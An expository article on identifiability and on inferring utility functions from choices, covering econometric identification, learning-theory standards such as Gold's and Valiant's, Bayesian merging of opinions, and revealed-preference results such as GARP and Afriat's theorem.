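# Identifiability and the inference of preferences from choices

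## What identifiability means

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out its true value. If two values would produce the same data, we can't tell which is true, however much of that data we collect. The notion comes mainly from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates economic relationships from data, and its textbook example is the market for a single good. Buyers and sellers together determine the price and quantity, so a record of prices and quantities reflects the behaviour of both. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the field, Lewbel (2018) traces the recognition of this problem to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve, revealed by shifts in demand.

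Preferences raise the same difficulty. Economists and decision theorists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. An observer cannot see these numbers and has to infer them from the person's choices. Identifiability here concerns how much she could infer if she could observe as many choices as she liked. Economists have worked on this question since the 1930s, and machine learning researchers now ask it too, because they train systems on goals inferred from behaviour.

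### Parameters and distributions

A statistical model is a family of hypotheses about how data arise. Each hypothesis carries a label, the parameter θ, which may be a number, a list of numbers or a whole function. Each hypothesis also implies a probability distribution P_θ over the data that an observer might see. The model is therefore a map from parameter values to distributions, θ ↦ P_θ, and the parameter is identifiable when this map is one-to-one:

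θ₁ ≠ θ₂ implies P_θ₁ ≠ P_θ₂.

Two parameter values with the same distribution are observationally equivalent.

Suppose an instrument returns the product of two unknown numbers, a and b, plus a random error that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The parameter is the pair (a, b), but the distribution of the readings depends only on the product ab. If the average of many readings settles near 6, the pairs (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−4, −1.5) all fit equally well. More readings would give a more precise estimate of the product, but they wouldn't show which pair is correct.

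The readings still reveal the product ab. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2007) defines a function g(θ) of the parameter as identifiable if it has the same value at all observationally equivalent parameter values. By this definition, ab is identifiable, and so is the fact that a and b have the same sign, but a alone is not. To find a, the observer needs other information, such as a separate measurement of b.

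### From sample to distribution, and from distribution to structure

The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949) made the logic of such cases explicit in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*. He divided inference from observations to economic behaviour into two steps. The investigator first uses the observations to infer their probability distribution, and then uses that distribution to infer the behaviour that generated it. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) gave the general formulation in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. In their terms, a "structure" is a complete account of how the data arise, consisting of a particular distribution of the unobserved variables and the particular relationships that connect these to the observed ones. A "model" is the set of structures that the investigator is prepared to consider. Every structure generates exactly one distribution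 of observations. The identification problem is whether only one structure in the model could have generated that distribution.

More data helps with the step from sample to distribution. Lewbel cites the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, which guarantees that if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the share of them at or below each value converges to the true probability, uniformly over all values. More data cannot help with the step from distribution to structure, because that step already assumes exact knowledge of the distribution, which is all a larger sample could supply. Koopmans and Reiersol call this knowledge "the limit of statistical inference". Investigators can approach it but never quite reach it. Assuming they have it separates the errors that come from a finite sample from the gaps that would remain in an infinite one.

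Their simple example is a straight line. Two quantities satisfy η₂ = α + βη₁ exactly, and an investigator wants to know the slope β. She can measure each quantity only with error, so she observes y₁ = η₁ + u₁ and y₂ = η₂ + u₂. The errors have mean zero, are jointly normal, and are independent of η₁, though they may be correlated with each other.

Assume that η₁ is normal as well. The pair (y₁, y₂) then follows a joint normal distribution, which five numbers describe completely: two means, two variances and a covariance. Writing v for the variance of η₁, the last three must satisfy

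var(y₁) = v + var(u₁),
cov(y₁, y₂) = βv + cov(u₁, u₂),
var(y₂) = β²v + var(u₂).

Suppose the observed variables each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. A slope of 1 fits, with v = 1 and uncorrelated errors of variance 1. A slope of 0 also fits, with v = 1, error variances of 1 and 2, and an error covariance of 1. So does a slope of −1, with v = 1/4, error variances of 7/4, and an error covariance of 5/4. Any slope fits if v is small enough, because the errors can account for the rest of the variances and covariance, and the intercept α can be chosen to match the means. The investigator could therefore know the distribution of her measurements perfectly and still have learned nothing about β.

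Now suppose η₁ follows a skewed distribution instead, with everything else unchanged. Normal errors are symmetric and add nothing to the third moments of the data. If m₁ and m₂ are the means of y₁ and y₂, the average of (y₁ − m₁)³ therefore equals the third moment of η₁, and the average of (y₁ − m₁)²(y₂ − m₂) equals β times that moment. Dividing the second average by the first gives the slope. More generally, Koopmans and Reiersol state that the slope is determined whenever the observed distribution is not normal, and they prove it where suitable higher moments exist.

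So within the same model, β can be identified under one true structure but not under another, and the investigator can find out which case she is in by testing whether the measurements are normal.

In the market example, a piece of outside knowledge makes it possible to identify the true schedules. Suppose that buyers demand 10 − p units at price p, that sellers supply 2 + p units, and that random shocks shift both schedules from week to week. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives 22/3 − p/3, which slopes downwards and could be mistaken for demand. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives 5.2 + 0.2p, which slopes upwards and could be mistaken for supply. If the shocks are mixed in the same proportions, every price and quantity the market produces satisfies the false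 pair of equations as well as the true pair. But under the false demand schedule, buyers appear only a third as responsive to price as they are.

Koopmans then adds rainfall, which affects supply through the harvest but does not enter the demand equation and is independent of the shocks. Any mixture of the two equations would now contain rainfall, so the prankster can no longer pass off a mixture as the demand equation. Demand is therefore identifiable, provided that rain really does affect supply. Supply is not identifiable, because a mixture that contains rainfall still has the right form for a supply equation.

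Identification here depends on the assumption that buyers do not respond to rain, which could not have come from the record of prices and quantities. Koopmans and Reiersol saw that investigators might be tempted to add assumptions merely to make the quantity they are interested in identifiable. They insist that investigators should instead base a model on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly on simplicity.

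### Partial, local and practical failures

Econometricians call a quantity point identified if unlimited data would narrow it to one value, and this is what "identifiable" means without further qualification. Often the data can narrow a quantity only to a set of values, and it is then partially identified. Lewbel gives the example of a survey that records what share of their budgets households spend on food. The average share is 30 per cent. The investigator wants the average share spent on clothing, which the survey did not cover. Shares cannot be negative and must sum to one, so the average clothing share lies between 0 and 70 per cent, and a larger survey of the same kind would not narrow that range.

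Partial identification is much more useful than no identification. In the straight-line example with normal variables, the data alone are compatible with every slope. If the investigator has good reason to think that the two measurement errors are uncorrelated, the covariance equation becomes βv = 1. Because neither error variance can be negative, the slope must then lie between 1/2 and 2. She now knows that the line rises, which may be all she needed to know.

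A parameter value is locally identifiable if no nearby value is observationally equivalent to it, even if a distant one is. If the two factors in the instrument that returns ab are known to be equal, an average reading of 6 leaves two candidates for their common value, about 2.45 and −2.45. These are far apart, so each is locally identifiable, and knowing the sign would decide between them. *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) connected local identifiability to the information matrix, which measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. Under regularity conditions, a parameter value is locally identifiable if and only if this matrix is nonsingular, meaning that every small movement of the parameters changes the distribution to first order. When a and b are both free, the matrix is singular because they can move along the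 curve ab = 6 without changing the distribution.

Scarce data is a different problem. A parameter may be identifiable even though the available sample leaves a wide range of values plausible. This happens in the straight-line example when η₁ is only slightly skewed. The slope is then the ratio of two third moments that are both close to zero, so small sampling errors can change the estimate greatly. How much data is needed depends on how much the distribution changes with the parameter, and even a very large sample can be too small. Dufour and Hsiao recall a study of the effect of schooling on earnings that used 329,000 observations. It relied on instruments, variables that are supposed to shift schooling and to affect earnings in no other way. When other economists replaced the instruments with randomly generated numbers, they obtained very similar estimates and standard errors. The original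 instruments had evidently shifted schooling so little that they provided almost no information about its effect on earnings.

Practical and true non-identifiability can look much the same in a single data set because both produce unstable estimates. A larger or better-designed sample of the same kind fixes the practical problem, but true non-identifiability requires another kind of data or a further assumption. A Bayesian prior can favour one of two observationally equivalent values, but the data will not change how probable one is relative to the other.

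### Preferences as the hidden quantity

For preferences, the hidden quantity is a utility function u and the data are choices. A behavioural model connects the two. It is an assumption about how a person with a given utility function would choose, and it plays the same role as the structural equations in the market example. One simple behavioural model assumes that the person always chooses the available option with the highest utility. Another assumes that she usually does but sometimes makes a mistake. Without some such assumption, we could infer nothing about utility from a record of choices.

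Hidden quantity and behavioural model together determine what the observer would see. Write f(u) for the data that a chooser with utility function u would produce in the limit of unlimited observation. This may be a list of choices or, where choice is partly random, a probability distribution over them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a general framework on this function. They work with reward functions, which assign numbers to the steps of a task, but the definitions carry over to utility functions unchanged. The invariance partition of f sorts all possible utility functions into cells, and u₁ and u₂ fall in the same cell when

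f(u₁) = f(u₂).

A cell is thus a complete set of observationally equivalent utility functions. With unlimited data, the observer can determine which cell contains the true function, but not which function in that cell is the true one.

A person chooses between an apple, a pear and a plum, two at a time. She always picks the one with the higher utility, and says so when she is indifferent. Her choices reveal how she ranks the three fruits. There are thirteen possible rankings, counting ties, so the infinitely many possible utility functions fall into thirteen cells, one for each ranking. The assignments (100, 99, 1) and (100, 2, 1) share a cell, since both rank the apple first, the pear second and the plum last.

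All this requires the behavioural model to be true. If it is misspecified, meaning that the chooser behaves differently, an observer with unlimited data can find the one cell that matches the data and still have the wrong cell. Skalse and colleagues list this among the limits of their results, along with the fact that real data sets are finite.

Whether the spread within a cell matters depends on what the observer wants the utility function for. Let g(u) be whatever she means to compute from it: a prediction, a recommendation, a decision on the person's behalf. The ambiguity is harmless for that use when, for all utility functions u₁ and u₂,

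f(u₁) = f(u₂) implies g(u₁) = g(u₂).

Any member of the right cell then gives the right answer. This is Dufour and Hsiao's definition of an identifiable function, so an observer can tolerate the ambiguity exactly when what she wants to compute is identifiable. If she only wants to predict which fruit the person would take from a bowl with all three, both assignments give the apple, and so does every other function in their cell. But suppose she wants to predict whether the person would rather have the pear for certain or toss a coin for the apple or the plum, and that the person chooses by average utility. The coin toss is worth 50.5 under either assignment, while the pear is worth 99 under one and 2 under the other, so the pairwise choices are not enough to make this prediction.

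The observer also can't remove this ambiguity by processing the same choices more cleverly. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything she can compute from the data alone is at least as ambiguous as the data, because two utility functions that produce identical choices also produce identical summaries of those choices.

The ambiguity between temperature scales is harmless for some questions and harmful for others. Suppose an observer wants to assign a temperature to each day, but can tell only which of two days was warmer and which of two changes in temperature was larger. Celsius and Fahrenheit both fit every such comparison, because the conversion F = 1.8C + 32 changes only the unit and the zero point, so the two scales fall in the same cell. She can use either scale to find which of two cities is warmer on average over the year, since the conversion never reverses the order of two averages.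 But if she wants to know how many times as hot one day was as another, the answer depends on the scale. A day at 20 °C is twice as hot as a day at 10 °C by the Celsius numbers, but 1.36 times as hot by the Fahrenheit numbers, 68 and 50, and her comparisons cannot determine which ratio is right.

Using Celsius to compare cities is a normalisation, a convention that picks one member of a cell when nothing of interest depends on the choice. Lewbel warns that economists sometimes use the word when something of interest does depend on the choice. In his example, a survey asks people whether they would pay more than a stated price for a product. If a researcher wants only to predict the share of people who say yes, she may double the numbers that represent their valuations, as long as she also doubles the scale on which she compares them with the price. If she wants to report the average amount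 that people would pay, a doubled valuation is wrong, because the valuations have to be in dollars, the unit fixed by the stated prices.

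## Learning to predict without learning the cause

If two utility functions produce the same choices, an observer who has picked the wrong one will still predict those choices correctly. Whether she has learned anything about the chooser's preferences depends on what we count as learning. Learning theory studies mathematically how a learner can get from examples to a general rule, and Heinz (2015) notes that much of the argument in the field is over which definition of learning is right. Three definitions are relevant here, one from E. Mark Gold, one from Leslie Valiant and one Bayesian, and none of them requires the learner to choose correctly between observationally equivalent hypotheses.

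### Settling on a correct hypothesis

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes a model of language learning that Gold published in 1967. In the model, a language is a set of sentences, which are finite strings of symbols. The learner receives an endless list of sentences from the language, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence appears at least once. Gold called such a list a text. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language she is hearing. She identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, her guess is correct and never changes. To learn a class of languages, she must do this on every text for every language in the class.

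In Gold's model, a learner guesses a language by naming it, using something such as a grammar or a program that lists the sentences. One language can have many names, and a guess is correct if it names the right set of sentences. Johnson describes two grammars that both generate every string of an even number of a's. One adds two letters at one end, and the other adds a letter at each end, so they give the string aaaa the structures [[aa]aa] and [a[aa]a]. A learner who sees only the letters may settle on either grammar and succeed, even if the speakers around her use the other one. In the same way, an observer who watches a person choose between fruits two at a time succeeds if she picks any utility function that ranks the fruits in the right order.

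Gold also proved that no learner can identify, from texts alone, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. In a simple case, L₁ contains only the string a, L₂ contains a and aa, and so on, while L∞ contains every string of a's. Suppose we repeat a until a learner guesses L₁, then add aa and repeat both strings until she guesses L₂, continuing in this way with longer strings. If at some stage n she never guesses Lₙ, the list continues as a text for Lₙ, which she fails to identify. If she always makes the next guess, every string of a's eventually appears, so the list is a text for L∞, but she fails to identify it because she changes her guess infinitely often.

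These languages are not observationally equivalent, because a whole infinite text lists exactly the sentences of its language and so identifies it. The learner fails because she has to settle on an answer after finitely many sentences, and any finite list that fits L∞ also fits one of the finite languages. So identification in the limit can fail even though unlimited data would single out the language. It can also succeed when no amount of data would single out the grammar.

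The difficulty disappears if an informant also tells the learner which strings are not in the language. The learner can guess L∞ until she hears of an excluded string, and from then on guess the smallest language that contains every string she knows to be in the true language. This strategy works for every language in the example.

Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem to show that children must be born with constraints on which languages they can consider. Johnson disagrees, because Gold's standard differs from the one that children meet. Children need only acquire something close to the language around them, from ordinary speech, within a few years. Gold requires an exact answer on every text, however strange, but sets no deadline. With a deadline at the nth sentence, no learner could meet his standard for any two languages that share a sentence, because a text could repeat that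 sentence n times and then continue in the language the learner had not guessed.

### Low error on familiar cases

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, allowed a learner some error and a small chance of failure. The learner receives positive examples of a concept, drawn at random from a distribution D, and for some classes of concepts it can also ask whether a particular case is an example. It then produces a program for recognising the concept. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, where h is a chosen number such as 100, the program must never accept a case outside the concept, and the examples it misses must have a total probability of at most 1/h under D. A class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm achieves this for every concept in the class and every D, in time polynomial in h and the size of the problem. Researchers now call this probably approximately correct learning,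 where "probably" allows for an unlucky sample and "approximately" for the remaining error. Valiant notes that one could also allow the program to accept a few wrong cases.

Valiant gives the example of an urn that holds a very large number of marbles, each of one of S types. A learner draws marbles at random to find out which types there are. Valiant shows that after 2h(S + ln h) draws, the probability is above 1 − 1/h that the types she has missed make up less than 1/h of the urn in total. With ten types and h = 100, that is 2,921 draws, whatever the proportions of the types. She may never see the rarest type, but she will seldom draw it later from the same urn. If someone refilled the urn mostly with that type, the guarantee would no longer hold.

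The same is true of choices. Suppose a shop always offers apples and pears but has plums on only one day in 200. A customer ranks the apple first, the pear second and the plum last, but an observer wrongly believes that the customer ranks the plum first. The observer's predictions fail only on days with plums, which are half of one per cent of days, so she meets a standard that allows one per cent error. If the customer went on holiday to a place where every shop sells plums, the observer would be wrong every day. The customer's preference for apples over plums is identifiable from choices in the original shop, since the plum days would eventually reveal it, but the observer can meet Valiant's standard without learning it.

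Conversely, a function may be identifiable but not learnable in Valiant's sense. His example is a cipher that is secure even against an attacker who can have any message encrypted. Unlimited examples would determine the encryption function, because they would include its value for every message. But if the cipher is this secure, no feasible computation could recover even an approximation to the function from a manageable number of examples.

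### Forecasts that converge

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability, and revises it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. She forecasts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, two such learners who watch the same data will come to agree about the future. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem precisely. Let P and Q be the learners' probability distributions over infinite sequences of data, and suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability one under Q, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks to zero. If Q is the process that generates the data, P's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

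When the condition holds in both directions, the learners agree on which events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). When it fails, their beliefs may never move closer together. If one person is certain that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads and another is certain that the chance is 60 per cent, they will still disagree completely about the long-run share of heads, however many tosses they see.

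QuantEcon simulates two forecasters who both allow for every possible bias of a coin. A sceptic initially expects heads 11 per cent of the time and an optimist 89 per cent, while the true chance is 65 per cent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by just over one percentage point, and the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this case, because each prior spreads its probability smoothly over all biases and so gives probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 65 per cent, which is certain to occur. A different theorem shows that the two forecasts still converge.

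In all these cases the learners come to make the same forecasts of the data, but they may still disagree about what produces it. If their explanations are observationally equivalent, the data cannot resolve the disagreement.

### Why the odds between equivalents never change

Let H₁ and H₂ be observationally equivalent hypotheses, and let D be any data that are possible under them. By Bayes' rule,

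P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]
= P(H₁) / P(H₂), because P(D | H₁) = P(D | H₂).

Suppose an observer knows that a person always takes the fruit with the higher utility. She considers three utility functions, each written as the utilities of an apple, a pear and a plum. She gives (100, 99, 1) a probability of 0.4, (100, 2, 1) a probability of 0.1, and (1, 2, 100) a probability of 0.5. The person then takes an apple rather than a pear, which rules out (1, 2, 100). The other two probabilities double to 0.8 and 0.2, so the odds between them are still 4 to 1, and they will be the same after a million more choices between pairs of these fruits.

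The observer may report that (100, 99, 1) is the most probable utility function, but she ranks it above (100, 2, 1) only because of her prior, since the person's choices provide no evidence for one over the other. A second observer who started with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 for the same two functions would end with 0.2 and 0.8. The two observers make identical forecasts about pairwise choices at every stage, yet the gap between their probabilities for (100, 99, 1) grows from 0.3 to 0.6. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a version of the merging theorem in which successful bets can discredit at least one of two forecasters unless their predictions converge. Bets on pairwise choices could not discredit either observer relative to the other, because their predictions about those choices never differ.

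Data can still change the probability of a claim that they can't settle. Suppose the person chooses between gambles by average utility, and consider the claim that she would rather have a pear for certain than toss a coin for an apple or a plum. Of the three utility functions, only (100, 99, 1) makes this true, so the first observer's probability for the claim rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when she sees the person take the apple. Florens and Simoni (2021) explain why in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. If we already knew the part that the data identify, here the ranking, the data wouldn't change our beliefs about the rest. But if the prior links the two parts, learning about the ranking also changes beliefs about the rest. This observer's prior linked a high ranking for the apple with a high value for the pear.

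That link may be wrong. If the true function is (100, 2, 1), the person would choose the coin toss, so the observer's forecast is now worse than it was before she saw any data, and no further pairwise choice will correct it. *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (1997) describes the same effect in estimation, where data can make the estimate of an unidentifiable parameter worse than the prior estimate, even as the sample grows. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, notes that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model if her prior probabilities sum to one, but there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because there are always some quantities about which she learns nothing from the data.

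A prior may rest on good evidence. If the observer has previously offered gambles to hundreds of similar people and found that four in five of those who rank the fruits this way value the pear highly, odds of 4 to 1 are sensible. The earlier study supports those odds, and this person's pairwise choices add no further support. Another observer might favour the simpler hypothesis, like the ideal language learner studied by Chater and Vitányi, although some have argued that simplicity does not single out the true preferences of someone who makes mistakes.

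### When prediction is enough

A shopkeeper deciding how many apples to stock does not need to know which of the two utility functions is true. An engineer who wants a machine to imitate the customer's choices from the same shelf does not need to know either. Any function with the right ranking is enough for both purposes, as long as the customer keeps choosing among the same fruits in the same way.

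An adviser may need more, because the two functions can lead to opposite advice if the customer asks whether to exchange her pear for a ticket in a raffle for apples and plums. Someone judging her welfare may also need more. When apples sell out and she has to take a pear, her utility falls from 100 to 99 under one function and from 100 to 2 under the other. If two customers want the last apple, a difference of that size could decide who should have it, provided that their utilities can be compared.

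Correcting a person's errors requires distinguishing what she wants from what she does. Suppose a shop always keeps its apples at eye level, and a customer takes one. She may like apples best, or she may take whatever is at eye level and would enjoy a pear more. The shopkeeper can use either hypothesis, because both predict that she takes an apple. A friend who shops for her needs to know which is true. So does anyone who wants to forecast what she will take after the shop rearranges its shelves, because the hypotheses then predict different choices.

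Each of these tasks can sometimes be done without a unique utility function, since the functions that fit the data may all lead to the same advice, and there are ways to choose cautiously when they disagree. Accurate prediction is not always enough for the easier tasks. An imitator that errs in one case in a hundred meets Valiant's standard, but its average error rate is a poor measure of success if the customer has a nut allergy and the errors fall on the days when the shop sells something that contains nuts.

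### Differences that no observation could show

It is reasonable to say that a temperature in Celsius and its equivalent in Fahrenheit are one claim in two notations, and that it makes no sense to ask which is true. Someone might object that the same applies to any two hypotheses that no observation could distinguish, so there is nothing here to learn.

Whether two hypotheses are observationally equivalent depends on the kind of data. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) distinguishes two reasons why a model may be unidentifiable. The investigator may have specified it badly, with redundant parameters, or her data may be inadequate, in which case she could identify the model by measuring other variables or the same ones more precisely. Two hypotheses may imply the same distribution for the data she has but different distributions for all the data she could collect.

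Most of the examples above are of this second sort. No choice between two fruits can distinguish (100, 99, 1) from (100, 2, 1), but if the person chooses by average utility, a single choice between a pear and a coin toss for one of the other two fruits would distinguish them. Moving the apples to a lower shelf would help to separate a taste for apples from a habit of reaching for eye level. Johnson makes a similar point about the two grammars. If the learner's data included the structure of each sentence as well as its letters, the grammars would generate different data, and the wrong one would not fit what the learner observed.

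The objection therefore depends on what "could" means. If it means that no data of this kind could show the difference, the principle is false, because it would imply that there was no fact about how much the person valued a pear relative to the other fruits until somebody thought of offering her a coin toss. The two functions imply different choices about the coin toss even if she dies before anyone offers it and nobody finds out what she would have chosen.

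If the objection means that no data of any kind could show the difference, it is much more plausible but applies to far fewer cases. The objector has to rule out other choices, the person's own reports, measurements of her body and brain, and any other relevant evidence. Doubling every number in a utility function is a good candidate for such a case, because it changes no choice between fruits or between gambles on them. But someone who thinks utility measures the strength of a feeling could reply that a person with doubled numbers feels everything twice as strongly, whether or not anybody can detect it.

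## Choices among certain outcomes

The simplest data on preferences come from choices in which a person knows what she will get, such as ordering a meal from a menu. Economists say that such a choice reveals a preference for the meal she ordered over the others she could have had. To construct a utility function from her choices, an observer must first infer how she ranks the meals, then assign numbers that agree with that ranking.

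### From choices to a ranking

A person's ranking of outcomes is complete if, for any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. A preference ordering is a ranking that is both complete and transitive.

Suppose a café serves curry, pasta and soup, but some days has only two of them, and a customer orders exactly one meal from each menu. Her choices fit an ordering if they are consistent, meaning that a meal she picks from a longer menu is also her pick from any shorter menu that includes it. If she chose curry over pasta, pasta over soup, and soup over curry, then whichever meal she picked from the full menu would be one she rejected on a shorter menu, so her choices would be inconsistent. A consistent customer therefore never chooses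 in a circle, and her choices between pairs rank the three meals. The same argument works for any finite number of meals.

A choice among certain outcomes does not show whether the person preferred what she chose or was indifferent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of notes on decision theory, points out that someone who orders curry may have been indifferent and picked at random. She may also have been wrong about her options, like a person who turns down a real banana because she thinks it is wax. Even a complete record of someone's choices does not rule out indifference. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a shopper who was indifferent between everything could have made any purchases. To learn anything from the record, the observer has to assume that the shopper was not totally indifferent, for instance by assuming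 that she would always rather have more.

Once the observer has an ordering of finitely many meals, she can find a utility function by counting. She gives each meal the number of meals that it is at least as good as, including itself, so soup gets 1, pasta 2 and curry 3. Counting fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, and some orderings then have no utility function. Suppose someone prefers longer holidays and, between equally long ones, warmer holidays, where length and temperature can each take any value in some range. For each length, utility would have to rise over an interval from a cool holiday to a warm one, and the intervals for different lengths could not overlap. Each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contained, but there are more possible lengths than fractions. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that preferences are continuous, so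 that a sufficiently small change in two outcomes never reverses a strict preference between them.

### Why the numbers are only ordinal

The customer who ranks curry above pasta and pasta above soup could have utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for soup, pasta and curry, or utilities of 1, 2 and 100. Both assignments predict the same choice from every menu.

In general, let u be a utility function that fits an ordering, and let h be any strictly increasing function. Then h(u(x)) is greater than h(u(y)) exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y), so the transformed function fits the ordering too. The converse also holds. If v is another function that fits, two outcomes with the same value of u are ones between which the person is indifferent, so they have the same value of v. We can therefore define h by

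h(u(x)) = v(x),

and h is strictly increasing because u and v rank the outcomes in the same way. The utility functions that are observationally equivalent to u are thus exactly its strictly increasing transformations.

With money, as with the three fruits, the observer learns the ranking but not how large the differences in utility are. Suppose someone always accepts the larger of two sums. Her utility for m dollars could be √m, with each extra dollar adding less than the one before, or m², with each adding more. No choice between sure sums would show which it is.

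In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that economists should stop treating utility as a numerical magnitude. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this threatened the advice to choose the option with the highest average utility, because which option that is depends on more than how the outcomes are ranked. The choice between a pear and a coin toss was an example. Inferring cardinal utility, which represents the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as their ranking, requires data on choices between lotteries.

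### What a finite record of purchases allows

An observer rarely sees a choice from every menu and is more likely to have a list of purchases with the prices at the time. Suppose that in week t a shopper buys the basket xₜ at prices pₜ, when any basket x would have cost pₜ·x. If the shopper prefers having more, the purchase reveals that xₜ is at least as good as any basket that would have cost the same, and better than any that would have cost less.

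A record of purchases can be inconsistent. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper spends $9 on four apples and one pear when one apple and four pears would have cost $6. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $9 on one apple and four pears when her first basket would have cost $6. Each purchase implies that she prefers the basket she bought to the other one, so the two conflict. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such cycles, of any length, in which at least one preference is strict.

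In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximisation places on a finite record. In the version of the theorem that Dziewulski and colleagues give, four statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases fit some preference ordering that is locally nonsatiated, meaning that however good a basket is, there is a better one arbitrarily close to it.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
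3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of weeks s and t.
4. The purchases fit some utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. (With a concave function, an average of two baskets is worth at least the average of their utilities.)

We can construct the function in the fourth statement from the numbers in the third. The number uₜ is the utility of the basket bought in week t, and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar that week. The utility of any basket x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all weeks in the record.

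The recipe also shows how several orderings can survive the same purchases. Suppose now that the shopper buys whichever fruit is cheap. In the first week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she spends $6 on four apples and one pear. In the second week the prices are the other way round, and she spends $6 on one apple and four pears. Each basket would have cost $9 in the week she bought the other, so neither purchase reveals anything about how the two compare. Afriat's inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂. With both λs equal to 1, any two utilities that differ by no more than 3 will do. Taking u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0 gives, for a apples and b pears,

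U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 6.

Taking u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2 gives

V(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 6 and 2a + b − 4.

Both functions fit both purchases. In the first week, for example, she could afford only baskets with a + 2b ≤ 6. None of these scores more than 2 under U or more than 0 under V, and the basket she bought scores exactly 2 and 0. But the first basket scores higher than the second under U and lower under V.

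If both fruits cost $1 in a third week, and she spends $5 on four apples and one pear when one apple and four pears would have cost the same, her choice rules out V. Every function that fits all three purchases must rank the first basket at least as high as the second. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states the general rule that, for baskets in the record, every locally nonsatiated utility function that fits the purchases ranks one at least as high as another exactly when a chain of revealed preferences connects them. In the terms of partial identification, the purchases identify these chains. An observer can use them to set bounds without assuming a formula for utility, and *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to test purchases for consistency, recover preferences and forecast demand in this way. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed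 Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a computer can check N purchases for violations of GARP in a number of steps proportional to N³.

No finite record of purchases can reveal some properties of utility. The first of Afriat's statements implies the fourth, so purchases that fit any locally nonsatiated ordering also fit a concave utility function. A finite record therefore never shows that a shopper's preferences are incompatible with concavity. Infinite records can reveal more. Philip Reny proved in 2015 that GARP still guarantees an increasing utility function that fits, but according to *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), he also found infinite records for which the function cannot be continuous or concave.

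### When more choices settle the ordering

The observer wants assurance that, with enough data, the orderings that fit her data will converge on the true one. *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) gives the classic result for shopping. The data are a complete demand function, which gives what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. According to the summary in *On the Recoverability of Risk and Time Preferences* (Polemarchakis and Selden, 1984), the shopper's preferences are unique and recoverable if they are continuous, monotone, strictly convex and "lipschitzian". Monotone preferences favour more over less. Strictly convex preferences favour a mixture of two equally good baskets over either one, so the shopper has a single best basket at any prices. The lipschitzian condition requires a degree of smoothness,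 and a utility function meets it if its slopes are continuous and always positive.

Nobody observes a complete demand function. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) report that Mas-Colell studied growing records of purchases in 1978. He assumed a limit on how sharply purchases can change with income and a condition on behaviour at the boundary. Under these assumptions, any sequence of preference orderings that fits a sufficiently rich and growing list of purchases converges to the ordering that fits the whole demand function.

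Chambers and colleagues prove a similar result for choices between two options of almost any kind. An experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, a series of pairs, and he must pick one option from each. At each stage, Alice selects a preference that fits all his choices so far. If three conditions hold, her selections converge to Bob's preference, no matter which of the fitting preferences she selects.

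The first condition is that the options form a mathematically well-behaved space, as baskets of divisible goods do. The second concerns the preferences that Alice considers possible. Each must be locally strict, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y such that the one near x is strictly better than the one near y. This rules out regions where Bob is indifferent between all the options. The set of preferences must also be closed, so that a sequence of them cannot converge to something outside the set. Finally, her experiments must be exhaustive. The options she uses must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she must eventually offer every pair of the options she uses.

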